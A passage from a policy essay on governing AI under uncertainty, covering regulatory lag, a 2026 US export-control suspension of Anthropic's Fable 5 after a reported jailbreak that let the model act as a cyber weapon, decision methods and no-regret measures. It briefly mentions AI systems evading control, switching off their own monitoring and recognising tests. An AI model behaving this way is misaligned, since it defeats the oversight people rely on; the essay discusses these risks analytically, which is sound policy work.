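| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 months | 13 months | 7 months |

Early warning is much less useful when harm grows quickly, so better monitoring can only partly make up for slow lawmaking. Above some speed, a government needs a response it has already prepared. If the first visible sign of a problem is a successful biological attack, the government has no time to act.

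### How long governments have taken

Edison's first central station in New York began selling electricity in 1882, and the first US National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. Insurers moved much faster because they would have to pay for fire damage. New York's fire underwriters issued wiring rules in 1881.

Enforcement could take years even when a rule existed. A New York law of 1884 required companies to bury their overhead wires in the largest cities, but they ignored it or fought it in court. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted above a crowded Manhattan street. The city began cutting down the wires within months, and for part of that winter much of New York went back to gas lamps and candles.

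The US government was slow to remove its restrictions on encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. The government restricted exports of strong encryption, and it opened a criminal investigation when PGP spread abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their Knight Columbia essay that officials also wanted backdoors so that the government could always read private messages. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the export controls, with the main relaxation in January 2000. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

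The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began a year later. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 move this date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

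| Case | Start | End | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring safety, US | First New York station, 1882 | National code, 1897 | 15 years |
| Overhead wires, New York | Law of 1884 | City cuts wires down, 1889 | 5 years |
| Encryption exports, US | PGP, 1991 | Main relaxation, 2000 | Almost 9 years |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 2021 | First high-risk rules, 2027 | 6.6 years |
| Two major Anthropic releases | Mythos, April 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 months |

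These figures are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. Even so, the time between the proposal of the AI Act and its first high-risk rules is about 40 times as long as the interval in the last row. A harm that doubled every year would have grown about a hundredfold in that time.

How widely people use a technology when the rules arrive is probably a better guide than the number of releases, because many new models are only slightly better than the last. In 1900 electricity still supplied only a small share of the power in American factories, and most of the country's wiring went in after the electrical code, so fifteen years was fast enough. By mid-2026, 45 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

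### Why faster laws are not enough

Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. But legislating faster can leave gaps in a law, as the EU's AI Act shows. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models. A faster process would have produced a law that missed a major development in the field.

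The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse where possible, and keeping alternatives available.

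But ignorance is not always the cause of the delay. Refinery workers died from the additive in leaded petrol in 1924, soon after it went on sale, and the United States did not fully ban leaded fuel for road vehicles until 1996. Better forecasting would not have helped much, because the danger was already known and powerful companies wanted to keep selling the product.

The dilemma also applies unevenly to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Withdrawing one version of a model is much easier than withdrawing AI from an economy that depends on it.

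The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Its latest edition, from February 2026, warns that policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was thinking of a technology that matures once, but with AI the problem recurs with each new model. If a careful study takes a year and a major model appears every two months, the results describe a model that is six releases old.

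A government can partly avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. It would still need to know who judges the evidence and what legal power they have.

### How governments plan

Some governments do plan for very capable AI. In the US defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must work out policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It must also study where the technology is heading, what rivals are doing and how people could keep the ability to override such systems. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. However, the committee covers only the armed forces' own policy and has no power over AI companies.

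*AI 2030 Scenarios*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five futures that differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is. They include one in which AI is highly capable but unpredictable and another in which it disappoints. Officials can check whether a proposed policy would work in each. In 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published four similar scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from a stall to an acceleration, and treated them all as plausible.

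Exercises like these can save time later, but only if someone acts on the findings. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which showed that the country was not ready for a severe one. When Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, officials had not fully carried out most of the recommendations. They could easily fail to act on AI scenarios too if no agency is given a task or a deadline.

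### The US export controls of June 2026

In 2026, a new AI model tested the American government's readiness. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected users. The White House prepared an executive order in response. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, it cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some critics feared that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, President Trump signed a version that cut early government access from 90 days to 30.

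*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

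Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. They share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards and was for general use. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. The day after the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. In it he complained about a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

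The government moved quickly two days later. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

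The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

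Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It later tested the evidence, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers could check it.

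Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a limited group to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to share information about serious jailbreaks.

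On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of review becoming the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad release by 8 July.

### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Groups with very different politics agree. The free-market R Street Institute described the June letter as the mandatory approval that the order said it did not create, with even less process. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

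Describing the arrangement as a licensing system seems partly fair, since two leading companies needed official agreement to sell their newest models. But a licensing system would normally also have published standards and a right of appeal, and this arrangement had neither.

Its legal basis was also weak. The letter relied on a power that lets the department impose controls immediately and without public consultation, which it had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, although the ban covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also unclear whether a foreign user who queries a model has received an export, because the user never gets the model itself. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside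 these controls. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

Export controls have long covered software and source code as well as physical goods, as Tech Policy Press notes. In June, they were applied for the first time to a service anyone could use from anywhere.

### Fast action without a plan

The episode can be read as evidence that governments can move fast. Officials stopped a model three days after its release, and within another three weeks its maker had fixed the reported weakness and put it back on sale. Legislatures work much more slowly. If the danger was as serious as Sacks described, the quick response was valuable.

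But the government was fast mainly at enforcement. Officials learned of the problem from a single company's report and had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the failure was this lack of a trusted, standard process. That criticism holds even if the government was right about Fable.

Anthropic began to draft a standard for jailbreaks only afterwards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. These are sensible questions, and an official with agreed answers on 12 June could have compared Fable with older models before deciding. Awkwardly, though, the drafters include the company whose models the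 government had banned and the one that reportedly raised the alarm.

The government's framework was ready in early August, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had come out, but the White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

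The framework also excludes open models. The June letter showed that the government can act quickly where control is easiest. It worked because an American company ran Fable on its own servers and obeyed at once. A similar letter could not retrieve a model that people had already downloaded, and Kapoor and Narayanan think open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

So the administration improvised. It had an executive order, a legal tool and government testers who knew the model, but no rule, agreed before the crisis, about what evidence justifies stopping a model and what the company must do to get it back. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write one, with a temporary power to restrict a model, compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. Such a law could make the next intervention quick and predictable, but passing it would be slow.

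### What existing regulators already cover

People who hold the normal technology view reply that governments can usually build on existing rules. Most AI is used in activities that already have regulators and laws, such as medicine, banking, transport and hiring. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by 2025, without waiting for a general AI law. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

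Such regulators can act quickly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The company needed a permit and the department already had the power to suspend it, so no new legal theory was needed. Giving regulators such power in advance is probably the best answer to the pacing problem, and it makes the long wait for the AI Act seem less alarming than it does in the table above.

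Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on expected harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible and bypasses normal procedure. Early voluntary testing ranks low on their scale. The June letter had all three features. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking but concede that accumulated vetoes and procedures have weakened the US government's ability to do it, which makes quick action by the president tempting.

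Sector regulators have a harder time overseeing a general-purpose model. Fable could help a hospital, a bank or a burglar, and no sector regulator was responsible for the model as a whole, which helps explain why officials used export law. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without a federal AI law, the government can do little except stretch other laws to cover AI.

Regulators of products and services also see little of how AI companies use their own models before anything is sold. The new framework may not help much. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. By then, a company may have been using the model in its own research for months.

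## Does preparing for harder scenarios also help in milder ones?

A government that wants rules, staff and legal powers in place before a crisis must pay for them before anyone knows whether the crisis will come. People who favour planning for the harder scenario, in which strong AGI arrives soon and may be difficult to control, usually argue that doing so is worthwhile even for a government that expects the milder one.

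### The argument

The argument has four premises:

- The chance of the harder scenario is too large to ignore.
- Being unprepared for it would cost far more than preparing for it needlessly.
- Much of the preparation is useful even if the harder scenario never comes.
- Preparing only for the milder scenario would leave a society exposed to the harder one.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that AI may turn out only as important as the personal computer or the internet. But it puts the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at more than half and says one could easily start in the next ten years. It also argues that much of the preparation would waste little if nobody ended up needing it. It compares this to home insurance, which a family has to buy before there is any sign of fire. One kind of preparation that takes few resources is an "if-then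 commitment", in which a company or government decides in advance what safeguards it will adopt if a test reveals a particular dangerous ability. Until that happens, the main expense is designing and running the tests.

The economist Anton Korinek made a similar case for economic policy. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes three futures: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. Korinek gave each a more than 10 percent chance. Investors who can't tell which companies will succeed buy shares in several, and Korinek thinks governments should hedge too, by checking how their taxes and safety nets would perform in each future and reforming whatever would fail. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first in all three futures. In the two AGI futures, they then collapse as machines become able to do all work, while output grows much faster.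 A government that had planned only for business as usual would still be relying on wage taxes when wages collapsed.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that governments immediately start work on the most challenging scenarios.

If the harder scenario is likely enough and bad enough, preparing for it is worthwhile even when the preparation has no other use. A government should also prepare, however unlikely the harder scenario is, if the benefits in the milder one alone would justify the cost. Most real proposals fall between these two cases, so it helps to estimate the probabilities, costs and benefits.

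### A table of losses

The figures below are invented. They measure how much a society loses in each case, on a scale where 100 is the loss from meeting the harder scenario unprepared.

| | Harder scenario | Milder scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 40 | 10 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance of the harder scenario. The expected loss from preparing is 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 30*p*. The expected loss from not preparing is 100*p*. Preparing is better when 10 + 30*p* < 100*p*, so when *p* is greater than 1/7 (about 14 percent).

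In general, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *B*), where *C* is the cost of preparing needlessly and *B* is the loss that preparation avoids in the harder scenario. Here *C* is 10 and *B* is 60. The threshold is quite sensitive to these figures.

| Assumption | *C* | *B* | Prepare if the chance is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the first table | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Half the preparation pays for itself in the milder scenario | 5 | 60 | 8% |
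| Needless preparation does three times as much damage | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Preparation prevents only a little of the harm | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The last row matters because preparation is good insurance only if it works, and nobody has shown that current proposals would cut the losses from the harder scenario by more than half.

Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* reports a survey by Karger and colleagues in which economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent, almost exactly one in seven. Rapid progress here means AI that compresses years of research into days and can work in any home or factory. The match with the table is a coincidence, since the table's losses are invented and the survey asked about AI's abilities, not about whether people could control it.

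The economists' other answers matter more because they bear on how bad the harder scenario would be. They expected unemployment in 2030 to be about the same whether AI progress was slow or rapid. For 2050, their median forecasts of annual productivity growth were 2 percent after slow progress and 4 percent after rapid progress. Someone who believes these forecasts would put the economic loss from being unprepared far below 100. But the economists disagreed most about the rapid case, where some expected annual growth above 10 percent.

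Forecasters' disagreement about what AI's abilities would do to the economy explained about 50 times as much of the variation in their 2030 GDP forecasts as their disagreement about the abilities themselves, which explained only a tiny part. Planners may therefore learn more from studying how large the losses would be in each scenario than from refining the scenarios' odds. A loss as high as 100 depends mainly on dangers that GDP forecasts capture poorly, such as an engineered pandemic, a coup or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

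The table also leaves out intermediate options. Suppose a government adopts a modest programme of expert staff, reporting rules and better defences, with a loss of 60 in the harder scenario and 2 in the milder one. The expected loss is 2 + 58*p*. This is lower than the expected loss from doing nothing when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent, and higher than that from full preparation only when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. When *p* is 14 percent, the modest programme has an expected loss of about 10, compared with about 14 for either doing nothing or preparing fully.

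In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose something close to this modest programme. They want governments to build the ability to regulate without regulating much yet. Governments would gather information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. They say optimists and pessimists would disagree about how to use this capacity but should agree on building it.

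They also make a much stronger claim, that if transformative AI may arrive soon, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. This argument is too broad, because it would also justify nearly unlimited spending to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and governments have limited money and attention.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some decision methods don't use probabilities. The simplest is minimax regret. Regret is how much more a choice loses in a scenario than the best available choice would have lost. In the harder scenario, for example, doing nothing loses 100 and full preparation loses 40, so the regret of doing nothing is 60.

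| | Regret in the harder scenario | Regret in the milder scenario | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full preparation | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest programme | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| No preparation | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is full preparation. Applying the rule doesn't require estimating how likely strong AGI is.

However, using minimax regret still requires a rough judgement of probability. With only two options and two scenarios, it gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely, so it would recommend full preparation over none even if the harder scenario had a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone therefore has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include in the table.

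A more elaborate method is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people cannot agree on the odds or even on how the system works. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine the principle behind it, called robust satisficing. A planner who follows this principle looks for a policy that does well enough in a wide range of futures and gives up trying to find the best policy for the likeliest one. In outline, the method works like this:

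1. Planners propose a policy and decide what result they could accept.
2. They use a computer model to try the policy in thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that make the policy fail.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again.

Suppose that planners will accept no loss above 50. Full preparation stays within this limit in both scenarios, but the modest programme loses 60 in the harder one. The planners might then add an emergency law that takes effect only if AI passes a particular test. If this cut the loss in the harder scenario to 45 and raised the loss in the milder one from 2 to 3, the revised programme would stay within the limit and cost much less than full preparation. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, recommends this combination of robustness and adaptability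 for AI, on the grounds that trying to predict the one to three most likely futures is often futile.

Simulating many possible futures is less reliable for strong AGI than for rivers. Water managers can simulate a river in thousands of possible climates because they know how rivers behave. Nobody has a tested model of a society with strong AGI, so thousands of simulated futures could all share the same mistake.

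Robust policies can also be quite simple. A central bank usually compares the economy's output with an estimate of how much it could produce. Money and Banking notes that these estimates can be wrong in the same direction for years, as American ones were from 2002 to 2014, and that a break in the trend caused by AI could make them worse. A bank could instead follow a rule that responds to changes in economic activity, which doesn't require estimating how far output is from its potential. Misjudging AI's effects would then do less harm, though the bank would still set policy badly if it misjudged the economy's underlying growth rate.

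### Which measures help either way?

A no-regret measure is a policy worth its cost whichever scenario comes about. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list three categories of policy that they think qualify:

- Policies that make society more resilient in general, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for later action, such as research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
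- Direct safeguards, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team published a joint essay in Asterisk listing points they agree on. Both sides want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to hire people who can follow the technology. They also agree that wider use of AI is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it. The AI Futures Project had already described the two as perhaps "75% allies". Agreement between people with such different views of the future is better evidence for these policies than agreement within either camp.

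But a measure can appear on everyone's list without being worth its cost, so each one needs checking.

| Measure | Benefit in the milder scenario | Benefit in the harder scenario | Main cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Buyers and regulators learn how a company tested its product | Outsiders learn of very fast progress inside a company | Paperwork and exposure of trade secrets |
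| Independent audits | Auditors catch unreliable products | Auditors check safety claims before a company relies on a powerful model | Auditors are scarce, and models may recognise tests |
| Incident reporting | Regulators see patterns of error in hospitals or hiring | Governments get early signs of AI evading control | Companies may hide failures that harmed nobody |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff expose fraud and negligence | Staff warn about models that no outsider has seen | Staff may disclose sensitive information |
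| Technical staff in government | Agencies buy and regulate AI more competently | Officials can judge a warning within days | Salaries, and slow hiring rules |
| Cyber defences | Fewer crimes and outages | Attackers who use AI make slower progress | Defences may fail against far more capable AI |
| Biological defences | Protection from natural outbreaks | Protection from engineered ones | Stockpiles and spare capacity are expensive |
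| Safety nets | Support for workers who lose jobs | Income for people if most work disappears | Very expensive on a large scale |

Hiring technical staff probably comes closest to being a no-regret measure. A team of 500 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year, which is tiny for a large country, and they would also be useful for buying ordinary software. They take time to recruit and train. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models, a problem worth fixing however AI develops.

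Biological defences would be useful even if AI had no effect on biology. A vaccine factory is as valuable against a natural virus as against one that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments have long been accused of spending far too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome an increase prompted by fear of AI. But they object to treating old dangers as AI dangers and then concentrating on the AI, because restricting models does nothing about natural outbreaks.

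Better cyber defences would already have helped in October 2026, when many owners of servers were slow to fix the PHP flaws.

Whether transparency and incident-reporting rules work in both scenarios depends on their details. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want to know how people use AI and where it fails. The joint essay also warns against a secret intelligence explosion, which outsiders could detect only with information about a company's unreleased models. Under a reporting rule written for hospital software, officials would learn of a wrong diagnosis but might not learn of a research model that switched off its own monitoring. A law that covered both kinds of incident from the start would probably add little cost, since companies have their own reasons to record such failures.

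Audits are a weaker case because checking a model during training could slow a company down, and a small developer would feel the expense more than a large one. The two camps agree that audits should happen but don't say who should pay or what happens to a model that fails. Depending on those details, an audit could be much more like a licence than a cheap precaution.

Both camps also think that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Withholding control has little downside while AI is unreliable, because few sensible organisations would hand it over anyway. The downside could be far greater if AI became reliable and competitors began to delegate to it. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that people might reasonably hand over important decisions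 one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe, so the agreement is implicitly temporary.

Safety nets are the most difficult case. Korinek suggests a small basic income that a government could increase if necessary. Paying each of America's roughly 270 million adults $10 a month would cost about $32 billion a year. At $1,000 a month, it would cost $3.2 trillion, or nearly half of what the federal government now spends. Starting small would therefore let a government build and test the payment system, but it would still have to find the money for larger payments.

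An up-to-date payment system is probably a no-regret measure, because it would also be useful in an ordinary recession. In 2020 the US government began sending most adults $1,200 about two weeks after Congress approved the payments, because the tax agency already had many people's bank details. Some states' unemployment offices relied on decades-old software and kept claimants waiting for weeks. A permanent basic income large enough to live on is not a no-regret measure, because in the milder scenario most people would still have jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts expert opinion on AI and jobs into three groups and warns that the many unknowns complicate any effort to prepare. In testimony to American lawmakers, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published as *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek asks for reforms flexible enough to work in every scenario.

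Narayanan and Kapoor put some other policies, such as encouraging open models, in a fourth category because these policies would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

### How far ordinary preparation goes

If preparing for the milder scenario also dealt with the harder one, nobody would need a separate plan. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view, arguing that the defences a society needs against criminals who use AI, such as secure infrastructure, would also protect it from misaligned AI. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects such defences to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

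An exercise at the International Monetary Fund gives some idea of where economic policy might reach its limits. In December 2025, the fund and Korinek's research group brought together about 30 fund staff and 15 outside experts. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants discussed two scenarios in which AI reached the level of human experts within five years. In one, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slowed its spread, while in the other it spread rapidly through the whole economy.

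In scenarios with slow diffusion, existing budgets, central banks and financial rules came under gradual strain but still broadly worked. In those with rapid diffusion, income tax receipts fell just as more people needed help, and unemployment insurance that depended on having had a job became less useful. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that existing labour-market and welfare tools would probably not be enough. They recommend safety nets that don't depend on employment and more effective taxes on capital and monopoly profits.

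Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports a similar finding from a series of workshops in 2026, where many participants were uneasy that the solutions they had discussed might not be enough for the "Fast" scenario. Neither exercise is evidence that such a scenario will happen, because the organisers told people to assume it. But the IMF participants included specialists in the tools they judged inadequate, so their doubts are worth taking seriously.

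Faster change would also leave institutions less time to make decisions. Forethought imagines the events of the last century squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but legislatures would still have fixed schedules and treaties would still need signatures.

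Some agreements are also possible only in advance. Suppose two rival countries each think they might be first to build superintelligent AI. Forethought suggests that a country may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting wealth and power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. If the value of wealth rises with its square root, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. Both countries could therefore gain by promising to share, but once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. It would be extremely hard to make such a promise binding, so this is more a reason to start talks early than a policy ready for use.

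Early work can also be wasted. In Forethought's example, years of human effort on drug discovery would count for little if AI soon did the same work much faster. Forethought advises governments to concentrate on problems that arise before AI can help with them, or that leave little time to act.

### Are the chances too speculative to use?

The argument assumes that people can assign the harder scenario a meaningful probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses examples from astronomy and war to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty.

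Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They include a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, as well as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor do not class nuclear war as speculative. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

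They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of many similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

If estimates of the harder scenario's probability range from one in 1,000 to one in two, the loss table can't show which plan is better, because the threshold of one in seven (about 14 percent) lies inside that range. Ege Erdil's range for a software-driven explosion, 10 to 20 percent over three years, is much narrower but still includes the threshold.

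The problem is much smaller for cheap measures. By the formula above, a measure that avoids losses a thousand times as large as its needless cost is worthwhile at every estimate in that range. Protection for whistleblowers might meet that standard, but a large basic income certainly would not. The less people trust the probability estimates, the more the case for preparation depends on measures that are cheap or would also be useful in milder scenarios.

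The AI Futures Project replies that there is no clear line between speculative and ordinary risks. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. This part of the reply is convincing because, although research might show that some route to catastrophe is impossible, the danger also depends on what companies, governments and criminals choose to do, as it does with nuclear war.

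In its other reply, the AI Futures Project says it fears that calling AI risk speculative will lead to the same mistake some governments made with Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that most of the world does not change quickly most of the time, and that the worst forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. The growthers were right, and governments that waited for proof acted too late.

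One success does not prove much, as the project acknowledges by citing the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The growthers also had better evidence than people who worry about AI do now. They had daily infection counts and records of centuries of epidemics, whereas AI has fast-rising test scores but no growing series of disasters. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the size of the risk from AI, but better evidence about how to act under doubt. A health minister who put the chance of a pandemic at only one in five in January 2020 would still have been wise to order masks and tests.

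The two sides disagree less on this question than they appear to. The AI Futures Project reads Narayanan and Kapoor as advising governments to set speculative risks aside, but concedes that they never say so explicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, and for research that would reduce the uncertainty.

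"AI as Normal Technology" holds restrictions to a stricter standard than spending. It argues that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government can therefore pay for better defences against a risk it only suspects, but needs a stronger justification to require a licence for building AI models. The AI Futures Project answers that rules against bias in AI also rest on contested beliefs. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but treating spending and restrictions differently still seems sensible for a government that is unsure of the facts.

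### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

Even someone who takes the harder scenario seriously might think it too strange to plan for. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution. People then could usefully have asked how to prepare for an industrial society, but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they say that any strong AGI that arrives gradually is further off than people can reasonably foresee and plan for. If their own scenario happens, they expect to be better placed to prepare for whatever follows.

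Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, but the AI Futures Project guesses that the comparison implies a wait of perhaps 50 to 100 years. It expects transformative AI much sooner, but argues that a long wait would not excuse inaction, since people today wish earlier generations had limited public debt, built more houses and nuclear power stations, and been more careful with antibiotics.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than the project draws from them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistant bacteria as early as 1945. People knew about this problem and neglected it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor discuss problems that nobody can yet describe. The examples are most relevant to dangers that researchers have already identified, such as AI that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

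The value of other preparations depends partly on whether they require predicting details. Forethought agrees that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen the next century, so it favours institutions that make better decisions in general and measures that look good in many possible futures. It sees limited value in preparing now for technologies that would probably arrive late, such as advanced nanotechnology, beyond having a few people who understand them.

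Britain's factory inspectorate, created during the Industrial Revolution, is an example of this kind of preparation. In 1833 Parliament created four inspectors' posts to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills. Those inspectors could not have written rules for electric wiring, but when electricity reached the factories, Britain already had officials with the right to enter workplaces and long experience of dealing with factory owners. The inspectorate appointed its first electrical specialist in 1902.

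## When does preparing for a harder scenario make a milder one worse?

Factory inspectors and vaccine factories are useful to a government whether or not strong AGI arrives. However, a law that let only a few licensed companies build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligent system, but if no such system appeared, the law would leave those companies in control of a technology the whole economy used.

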